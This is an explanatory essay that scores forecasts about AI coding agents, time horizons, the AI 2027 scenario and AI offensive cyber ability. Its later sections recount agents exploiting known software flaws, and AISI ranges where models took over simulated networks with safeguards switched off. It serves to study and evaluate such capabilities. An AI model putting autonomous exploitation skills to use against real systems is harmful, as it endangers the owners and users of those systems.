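The experts' forecasts for the 2025 trial implied that developers would work about 1.6 times as fast with AI. The forecasts were wrong for the trial, but if the 2026 estimates for heavy users are even roughly right, some programmers have since reached that speed. No randomised comparison with people working without AI has confirmed a gain of that size among experienced developers on their own projects.

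The last row of the table has no named forecaster because it describes a common interpretation of the trial. The two rows above it list hopes without a date.

| Date of claim | Who | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 34 economists | AI cuts task time by 39% in METR's trial | End of the trial, mid-2025 | 19% more time | Too bullish |
| 2025 | 54 machine learning researchers | AI cuts task time by 38% in the trial | End of the trial, mid-2025 | 19% more time | Too bullish |
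| 2025 | The 16 developers | AI cuts their own task time by 24% | End of the trial, mid-2025 | 19% more time | Too bullish |
| July 2025 | Becker and colleagues | Experienced developers on large projects "may soon" see a significant speed-up | None | 4% to 18% less time in the follow-up, but unreliable | Cannot be scored |
| Mid-2025 | Denicola | The best hope for efficiency is many agents in parallel | None | Larger estimated savings for the METR employee who ran the most agents | Cannot be scored |
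| From July 2025 | Readers who took the trial result as lasting | AI keeps slowing experienced developers by about 19% | None | Both follow-up intervals end at 9% more time | Too skeptical |

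## Did autonomous agents arrive on schedule?

Running many agents at once, as Denicola hoped to do, saves time only if the programmer can leave each one alone for a while. Within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, people predicted that agents able to work unattended were close.

### Early demonstrations

On 26 March 2023 Yohei Nakajima posted a tweet that drew more than a million views, and a few days later he launched BabyAGI. The program used GPT-4 to create tasks toward a goal, such as growing someone's Twitter following, and then carry them out, according to VentureBeat's *As AI agents like Auto-GPT speed up generative AI race*. AutoGPT, which appeared at about the same time, could also copy projects from GitHub, send tweets and start other agents. By 21 April AutoGPT had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, where users star a project to bookmark it or show approval. Sequoia Capital's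 *Agents on the Brain* reported that number but said it was unclear how useful such programs were for real tasks.

Others were less cautious. The subtitle of Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* called agents the "next AI Killer App after ChatGPT". The forum post *On AutoGPT* predicted with certainty that memory, focus and planning would improve even without better underlying models, and said it was reasonable to expect several large jumps in ability. These predictions had no dates, so they can't be scored.

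GPT-4 turned out to be a bigger obstacle than the scaffolds, the programs built around it. Its 50% time horizon was about four minutes, and the late 2023 version often repeated actions that had already failed. A scaffold can give a model a to-do list and a memory, but the model still has to notice when its plan isn't working.

In March 2024 the startup Cognition announced Devin. Wu (2024) wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that it could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". Three days later, Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) showed that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the benchmark's GitHub issues. That was a big advance on the roughly 2% that the best model had resolved the previous autumn, but Devin still failed on about six in seven.

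Long chains of decisions are hard because small error rates compound. If a task takes a thousand decisions and one wrong decision ruins it, an agent that gets each decision right 99.9% of the time will finish only about 37% of such tasks. Real agents can repair some of their mistakes, so they can tolerate a higher error rate, but Devin's score suggests that its error rate was still far too high. Wu's claim gets no verdict because he was describing a product, not making a forecast.

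### Aschenbrenner's essay

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He expected AI to outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

He based this on the growth of effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in algorithms. He expected each to multiply effective compute by about 3.2 a year, for a combined tenfold increase. A year later, an audit found this pace roughly right, although individual models were up to a factor of three above or below the trend. Investment in data centres grew faster than he had projected.

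Aschenbrenner's forecasts about what the computing power would lead to are harder to grade. GPT-5.4 scored about 83% on GDPval, a benchmark of office work, which supports his claim about college graduates. Epoch AI tested models on its own daily work and none passed, which counts against the claim. As with Musk's use of "smarter", the verdict depends on the test chosen. *How did Leopold do?* noted in March 2026 that models had met the benchmarks without producing the qualitative leap he had described.

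The prediction about AI researchers runs to the end of 2027. It was still far from coming true in late summer 2026, when Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work. His clearest mistake was expecting open models, whose weights anyone can download, to fade. By mid-2026 the best were only three to six months behind the leading proprietary models.

### The year of agents

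In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Reflections* that "we may see" agents "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies" (Altman, 2025). Because he wrote "may", the prediction cannot be scored under the rules used here. Without that word it would have been too bullish, because AI wrote only about 22% of merged code at the end of the year and did a much smaller share of other kinds of work.

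Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, was less guarded and called 2025 the year in which ChatGPT would go from being very smart to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling in forms and booking hotels. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July, with an animation of it booking a trip. But Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* describes the agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Weil was partly right, since the product arrived but didn't do the job reliably.

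In January 2026, Newport concluded that the promised digital workers had not appeared and that nobody knew how to build them, though he made an exception for coding agents. His conclusion was fair for hotel bookings and paperwork, but programmers were buying agents in large numbers. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning revenue at a yearly rate of more than $500 million by September 2025 and, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), more than $2.5 billion by early February 2026.

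Revenue shows adoption, but not whether companies produced more. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study, reported by Ars Technica in October 2026, in which coding agents increased the amount of code but not of finished software. People had to review everything, which took up the time saved. Altman's claim was about the output of companies, where the evidence remains weakest.

Forecasts of how long agents could keep working did better. In 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, extended METR's trend to predict that models would work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it was expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. Its horizon at an 80% success rate was probably two or three hours. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division,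 expected agents to act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left in the year, the longest measured horizon is about a working week.

### Marcus's forecasts and the bet

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, made a skeptical forecast at the same time as Altman. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) predicted with high confidence that people would hype agents all year but that agents would stay "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases".

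Marcus was right. GPT-5 was too inconsistent on METR's tasks of a few hours for users to hand over such work without checking it, even though most of those tasks involved software, where agents were strongest. Several of his other confident forecasts were safer, such as that AI would continue to make things up. In the same post, he conceded that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI could raise another large round of funding.

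The day before, he had agreed a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The terms appear in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, and answer questions about its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
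- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for somebody who isn't an expert
- write Pulitzer-quality books
- write Oscar-quality screenplays
- make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

A panel of judges will decide what was feasible with about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

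If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. At those stakes, Brundage needs at least a 10/11 (91%) chance of winning to break even on average. They warned readers not to infer Marcus's own confidence from the odds. An early crowd of 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. If Marcus wins, a 91% forecast for Brundage would earn a Brier penalty of 0.83, close to the maximum of 1.

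The bet has a year to run, and the judges have not ruled yet. Brundage's case looks strongest in mathematics. In the summer of 2026, AI agents found answers to open questions, and proof-checking software has verified those answers. The agreed test is to translate 20 published papers without a single failure, which isn't quite the same task but requires much of the same skill.

The results on games are mixed. Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours in June, according to Planned Obsolescence. Slay the Spire 2, a newer card game, is closer to the bet's wording because people have had less time to publish guides to it online. Even with software built for that game, agents won 6 of 10 attempts at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a level two steps higher.

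Literary writing is especially important to the scoring because Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win. If AI falls short of both the Pulitzer and the Oscar standard, it has to succeed at the other eight tasks, including Nobel-quality science. In August, Cotra still referred in passing to "how poor AI agents' writing still is". Marcus therefore looks more likely to win, even though AI has already gone well past the level he expected in mathematics and programming.

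### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, called AutoGPT and similar programs the "next frontier of prompt engineering" in 2023. By October 2025 he thought the industry was overpromising. In Patel's interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said this would be the decade of agents, not the year.

He meant an agent that was something like an employee or an intern. It would need to use a computer competently, work with images and sound as well as text, and remember what people tell it from one day to the next. He thought these problems were solvable but difficult. He based the ten-year figure on about 15 years of watching other people's predictions in AI, and he admitted that it was an intuition.

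His own career supported part of the argument. At OpenAI he had worked on Universe, a project that trained agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that presses keys at random almost never completes a task, so it gets almost no rewards to learn from. He thought Universe came too early because researchers first needed language models that already understood what was on the page. AutoGPT had such a model, but it still wasn't good enough.

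Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only a day before he heard the Karpathy interview, and he noticed that they used the word differently. Willison meant a model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal, and coding agents of that kind were already good. Karpathy meant a human replacement that learns on the job, and Willison agreed that those would not arrive that year. Much of the argument over whether agents arrived on schedule is about which definition to use.

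Karpathy soon changed his mind about coding. In the interview he had said that agents were little help on nanochat, an unusual project of his, because they kept assuming that its code followed common patterns. Willison (2026) quotes a February 2026 post in which Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* (2026) reports that he saw the models cross "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December, about two months after the interview. It is too early to judge his longer-term claim about agents as employees.

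### The authors' grades for *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* was the most detailed public forecast of agents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was its lead author and the source of its date. His co-author Eli Lifland said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, but knew that each added detail made the whole story less likely to come true.

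In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's first nine months and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1 | Under 0.33 |
| 80% time horizon, curve as published | Superhuman coder in March 2027 | Behind the curve | 0.66 |
| 80% time horizon, corrected curve | Superhuman coder in March 2027 | On the curve | 1.04 |
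| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| AI's speed-up of AI software research | Rising from the 2025 estimate | Authors lowered that estimate | 0.17 |

The SWE-bench Verified forecast required a gain of 13 points in about three months, from a starting score of 72%. The best model gained 2.5 points, about a fifth of that.

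The time horizon has two grades because the first published graph contained an error. AI was a third behind schedule on that graph's curve (0.66) but very slightly ahead on a central curve from the authors' April 2025 model (1.04). The 0.66 is the fairer grade for the scenario because it is based on what was first published, though the 1.04 is better evidence about the authors' underlying model.

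Progress since then appears to have fallen well behind the corrected curve, which reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was about one working week in November. If its 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as for earlier models, it is about one working day. Closing that gap would take roughly four more doublings, or well over a year at the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo assumed in early 2026. The estimate is rough because the ratio may have changed, but an error of a month or two would still leave models behind schedule.

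The scenario's descriptions of everyday life with agents held up better than its numerical predictions. In its version of mid-2025, companies advertise personal assistants that few people use, while coding agents quietly start to change software development. Agents are impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month. All of this was broadly true, and the authors thought coding agents were perhaps slightly more reliable than they had expected. The scenario overstated the leading company's advantage, putting it three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the authors judged the real lead to be zero to two months. A reader asked which company was supposed to have that lead, since different companies were ahead in different areas.

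The scenario puts the jump from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. If everything continued at 65% of the forecast pace, the jump would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

All these grades come from the people who wrote the scenario. In spring 2026 the newsletter Second Thoughts published an outside assessment, whose author was less impressed by the 65%. He argued that much of it came from benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of real-world ability, and that the forecast of faster AI research mattered most. Kokotajlo replied that revenue measures real-world ability fairly directly and was by then ahead of the scenario. The newsletter's author estimated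 OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue at about $60 billion, which he called extremely high for such a young technology but low for one as capable as the benchmarks implied.

A reader of the newsletter made a more serious objection. *AI 2027* combines two stories. In the first, AI improves steadily until early 2027. In the second, it then automates its own research and transforms the world within months. Only forecasts from the first story have been graded so far, and good grades for those do little to support the second, because someone who expected steady progress and no sudden jump would have made many of the same forecasts for 2025.

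In its August regrade, the AI Futures Project found the scenario's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", very accurate. The mid-2026 part was less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as the scenario predicted, and the authors doubted that leading US companies had reached the predicted level of security. They had also expected AI to become much more prominent in public opinion, but the survey they chose showed no change. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind the American ones, close to the scenario's six.

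The forecast for research speed-up also looks more accurate than it did in February. In the scenario, AI makes software research at the leading company 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's October assessment of Anthropic implied a figure of 1.7 to 1.8. This is within the one-tenth tolerance, but METR's range was so wide that it barely tests the forecast.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo had already tried this in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, in "What 2026 Looks Like", which describes each year in turn. It predicted that in 2023 investors would invest heavily in startups building applications on top of language models, and that most of the applications would not work yet. That is a good description of 2023, when AutoGPT was released. It predicted that useful AI assistants would finally arrive in 2026, after developers learned to combine the broad knowledge of language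 models with the goal-directed training that had produced strong game-playing systems.

He was right that developers would train agents on top of language models, a method Karpathy also describes in explaining why Universe failed. Coding assistants became widely useful around the start of 2026, but general assistants lagged behind, so he was partly right about the timing. The forecast still allowed about five years for agents to arrive, at a time when Codex had only just become able to write short functions.

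### How the forecasts moved

The *AI 2027* team became more cautious during 2025. By the end of the year, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. They define this milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed course and brought their forecasts forward, to mid-2028 and mid-2030 respectively. Newly tested models had stayed on the faster trend of recent years. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, who now thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year rather than three. His new date was close to the rough median of 2028 that the team had given for a similar milestone in April 2025. Over that year, the forecasts had moved by more than a year in each direction.

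By August the team preferred to extrapolate uplift, since nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full automation. Their simple version assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a doubling time (D) of 5 months, a current uplift (u) of 2, and an uplift of 20 at which coding counts as automated (U). The gain, which is uplift minus 1, therefore has to grow 19-fold. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

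The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. If it were 1.2, about the best result in METR's unreliable follow-up experiment, the same formula would give May 2029. The doubling time is also uncertain. Part of the evidence for it comes from two different surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported a median uplift of 1.25 among 30 heavy users in September 2025 and a geometric mean of 4 the next April. Kokotajlo allowed for some of this by choosing a slower rate than the surveys implied.

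The team was somewhat reassured that extrapolating time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, but conceded that it might have been biased towards parameters that confirmed its existing views.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Some of Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecasts had underestimated the pace of AI progress. In January 2026 she published predictions for ten tasks, two in each of five areas. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier task in each area by the end of December, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. She scored the predictions on 13 August.

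| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a strong player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not done |
| Game design | Make a simple visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text adventure: not done |
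| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

Overall, she judged milestones to be arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She put mathematics well ahead, games and game design a bit ahead, and logistics and video about on schedule. The ten tasks alone are weaker evidence for a general speed-up. Her probabilities implied that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be done by the end of December. In August, with four and a half months left, two or three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones were done.

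Her time-horizon forecast gives clearer support. She predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought this was too conservative, and GPT-6 Astra has since passed 24 hours.

The mathematics paper was in doubt because it was unclear whether AI could write up its discoveries well enough. In October OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts by one of its models, with solutions or progress on hundreds of open problems, which removes most of that doubt. Planning the wedding is a more useful test of an agent as Karpathy defined it, because it takes months of emails, changes of plan and choices between suppliers. Cotra thought unreliability and poor judgement would hurt AI badly there. In 2025 Patel proposed a similar test, in which an AI does his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email. His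 median estimate for when AI would manage this was 2028.

| Date of claim | Who | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Kokotajlo | Useful AI assistants arrive | 2026 | Yes for coding, much less for other work | Partly right |
| Spring 2023 | Latent Space | Agents are the next killer app | None | Coding agents spread widely from 2025 | Cannot be scored |
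| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | AI outpaces college graduates | End of 2026 | High scores on tests, weaker on real work | Cannot be scored |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | AI can do an AI researcher's work | End of 2027 | Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research work | Not yet due |
| December 2024 | Brundage, against Marcus | AI can do at least eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | Judges have not ruled | Not yet due |
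| New Year 2025 | Marcus | Agents stay far from reliable | End of 2025 | GPT-5 gave mixed results on tasks of a few hours | Right |
| January 2025 | Altman | Agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Mainly in programming | Cannot be scored |
| Early 2025 | Weil | ChatGPT does things in the real world | End of 2025 | Product released, but unreliable | Partly right |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too bullish |
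| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | 80% time horizon follows the published curve | Early 2026 | 0.66 times the forecast pace | Too bullish |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Leading company earns $18 billion a year | End of 2025 | About $20 billion; both figures rounded | Right |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | AI research software work 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | About 1.7 to 1.8 in October, with a wide range | Not yet due |
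| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Best 50% horizon about a working week | Not yet due |
| 2025 | Schrittwieser | Models work alone for eight hours | Mid-2026 | About 12 hours at 50% success in February 2026 | Right |
| 2025 | Suleyman | Agents act over unlimited time horizons | End of 2026 | About a working week in November | Not yet due |
| October 2025 | Karpathy | Agents that work like employees take about a decade | About 2035 | Coding agents improved sharply within two months | Not yet due |
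| January 2026 | Cotra | Longest 50% time horizon of 24 hours | End of 2026 | About a working week in November | Too skeptical |
| January 2026 | Cotra | 20% chance that AI writes a top mathematics paper | End of 2026 | Hundreds of AI-written manuscripts in October | Too skeptical |

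## Were predictions about AI finding and exploiting software flaws right?

An agent attacking a program finds out immediately whether an exploit works and can usually try again, while an agent planning a wedding gets few clear signs of how well it is doing. That was a good reason to expect AI to learn hacking early, but until 2025 there was little evidence from real software.

The boldest dated forecast came from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023). His median forecast was that the large models of 2030 would be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics. He extrapolated from past rates of improvement because he thought the usual method, adding whatever improvement feels reasonable to today's system, gives estimates that are too low in a fast-moving field.

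His essay argued that hacking skill would improve along with general coding ability and that a model could search large bodies of code far more thoroughly than a person. He also guessed, very roughly, that the 2030 models would do several days' worth of human work before someone had to redirect them. His forecast is hard to settle early because there is no agreed test for "superhuman" hacking.

### GPT-4 and fifteen published flaws

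In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that an AI agent could already attack real software. They collected 15 known flaws in open-source programs and rebuilt the vulnerable versions in an isolated environment. They gave the agent a terminal, web search and the official description of each flaw. With GPT-4, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) within five attempts each. With nine other models, including GPT-3.5, it exploited none.

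GPT-4 succeeded on 40% of single attempts. At that rate, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 92% of the time, which is consistent with the best-of-five figure. Counting the best of five is reasonable for an attacker who can retry, although each failure on a defended network gives defenders a chance to notice the attack.

When the researchers withheld descriptions of the flaws, the agent exploited only one of the 15. They concluded that it was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

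Security researcher Chris Rohlf had already disputed the group's earlier paper on attacking websites in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024). He answered the new paper within the month, in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He had found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, mostly a few lines long, and the US government's vulnerability database linked to these exploits. An agent with web search could have looked them up. Nobody could check whether it had, because the researchers had withheld their prompts, code and outputs.

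The paper's numbers give Rohlf some support. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them. If a description had helped only by pointing to the flaw, the agent should have done about as well on the flaws it found itself. The gap would be explained if the descriptions let the agent look up ready-made exploits, or if they explained the flaws in useful detail. But the agent exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf had found public exploits for only 11, so it must have succeeded at least twice where he had found nothing to copy.

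Rohlf wrote that there was "still little evidence" that language models could discover or exploit complex or novel flaws. That was a fair description of the evidence in April 2024. He limited the claim to current models, though his title sounds more permanent.

Two months later the Illinois group published a follow-up, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), which split the work among several agents and tested them on 14 real flaws. The teams did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agents. But "zero-day" in the title means that the agents hadn't seen the flaws before. The researchers and the software's makers already knew about them. That June Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, noted in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, on his blog Schneier on Security, that the models weren't finding new vulnerabilities. In September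 a practitioner quoted on an IBM blog (Gregory, 2024) still thought of a language model as a co-pilot that needs human instructions.

It now looks settled that AI models can exploit one-day flaws, and anyone who took "can not" as a lasting limit was too skeptical. In 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built working exploits on its own for eight of the flaws they fixed. A browser is a much harder target than most of the small web applications in the 2024 test.

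### Contests and an essay in 2025

By October 2025 Schneier had changed his mind about how far the technology had come. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, he wrote with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron that AI agents "now rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers in sophistication".

They cited three results from that summer. The company XBOW had reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a site where people report flaws for rewards, after submitting more than 1,000 in a few months. Google had announced that its Big Sleep system had found dozens of flaws in open-source projects. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, systems from seven teams had together found 54 flaws in four hours of computing.

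The contest organisers planted the 54 vulnerabilities that the essay calls new. They hid these flaws in real programs so that they could count how many each system found. The systems also found some genuine zero-days, but these are not among the 54.

All three results are better evidence of speed and scale than of sophistication. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released shortly before the essay came out, and estimated that it would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI limited how much computing the model could use, and the contest teams built elaborate systems around their models. Even so, a model with that result isn't a rival to elite hackers. The essay also says that the most skilled people "will likely retain an edge for now".

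It forecast that AI would "eventually" excel at speed, scale, scope and sophistication. The forecast gave no date, so it can't be scored, but the direction was right, and models improved sharply within six months.

### Forescout's two rounds of tests

The security company Forescout ran similar tests in 2025 and 2026. It gave models four small tasks, two to find the flaw in a code sample and two to write an exploit for a deliberately vulnerable program.

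Of the 50 models tested in 2025, 55% failed the flaw-finding tasks and 93% failed the exploit-writing tasks. All eight models tested in 2026 found both flaws. Four wrote a working exploit for the easier program, and two of those, Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5, also wrote one for the harder program.

The percentages can't be compared directly because the two sets of models differ too much. The 50 included products sold on criminal forums, which did badly, while Forescout picked the eight from successors to the previous year's best and from models with good benchmark scores. Comparing the leading models is more informative. In 2025, the best three from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI spotted the first flaw, partly identified the second and helped a researcher write an exploit for the easier program. Two also helped with the harder one. So the leading models went from assisting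 a person to doing the work alone.

Part of that gain came from a change in setup. In 2025 a researcher chatted with the model and carried out its suggestions, while in 2026 the model worked as an agent with its own terminal. The switch didn't always help. Google's newer model failed on the harder exploit, which its predecessor had managed with a person correcting its small mistakes. Only half the models wrote an exploit in 2026, but that probably understates their ability, because OpenAI's model refused both exploit tasks on safety grounds.

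Forescout then ran a test closer to real work, in which each of the eight models searched five times for critical flaws in an old version of OpenNDS, a program that runs the login pages of Wi-Fi networks. Forescout's staff had already examined that version by hand, so they knew some of its flaws.

| Result | Runs out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Found a real critical flaw | 5 |
| Reported a flaw that didn't exist or didn't qualify | 28 |
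| Reported no critical flaw | 7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for three of the five successes. Kimi K2.5, which had written both exploits, raised a false alarm every time. A security team that acted on these reports would have wasted most of its effort. But in one of its successes, Claude found a previously unknown flaw that people had missed when they reviewed the code by hand. Forescout found three more such flaws by using more specialised software around the models.

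### A trend that kept speeding up

AISI measures hacking ability with a time horizon, much as METR does for software work, using self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. It timed human experts on over a third of the exercises and used expert estimates of how long the rest take.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Two other groups' measurements give similar figures. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models on 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculates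 that METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general.

A doubling time of D months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/D) in a year, so small differences in D matter a great deal:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
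| METR, software tasks | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Then two models went well beyond the faster trend as well. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. AISI's November estimate implied that the horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.5 in the five months to April, and its February estimate implied a factor of about 2.1.

AISI can't say how far beyond, because its tasks are too short to measure the two models' horizons. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted its limit on computing. AISI also had few human timings for those six tasks, so its difficulty estimates are weak for the tasks that matter most.

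AISI's limit on computing is another reason for caution. It allows 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each task so that it can compare old and new models, though it allows up to 100 million for its simulated networks. The newest models gain the most from more tokens, so the limit probably hides some of the recent growth. Lyptus found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At Lyptus's doubling time, that difference equals about ten months of progress.

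AISI's estimate rests on few models, but the faster pace doesn't depend on any one of them. Leaving out any single model gives a February figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI says its curve is not a forecast, but people use such curves as forecasts, and anyone who did so with the November figure expected slower progress than occurred.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that in mid-2026 the best models that anyone can download performed like leading proprietary models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

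### Simulated networks

AISI also builds cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, which nobody defends.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model continued to improve on capture-the-flag puzzles and improved significantly on longer attacks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one attack range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The two versions of Mythos Preview scored differently, so a test from the week a model is announced can be out of date a month later.

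AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with a hardened network and no deliberate way in, so a model had to find its own. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had taken over the network without help in every run they completed. Both did original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded.

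There were still no active defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, which made the task easier by an unknown amount. Even so, the result is strong evidence of technical ability, because this range did not have weaknesses built into it, unlike the ranges that had been hard in the spring.

### Was Mythos hype?

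When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the US think tank CSIS. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations early access so that they could fix their software. Skeptics suspected this was marketing, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about the same on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its release had caused no catastrophe.

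In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence on finding flaws and writing exploits separately. Epoch judged that Mythos was a real and large improvement at writing exploits, about seven months ahead of trend and well past GPT-5.5. It couldn't tell whether Mythos was also a large improvement at finding flaws, because Project Glasswing had produced a spike in newly reported vulnerabilities but had also brought a surge in spending. An organisation that spends ten times as much on searching and finds ten times as many flaws may be using a model no better than the last one.

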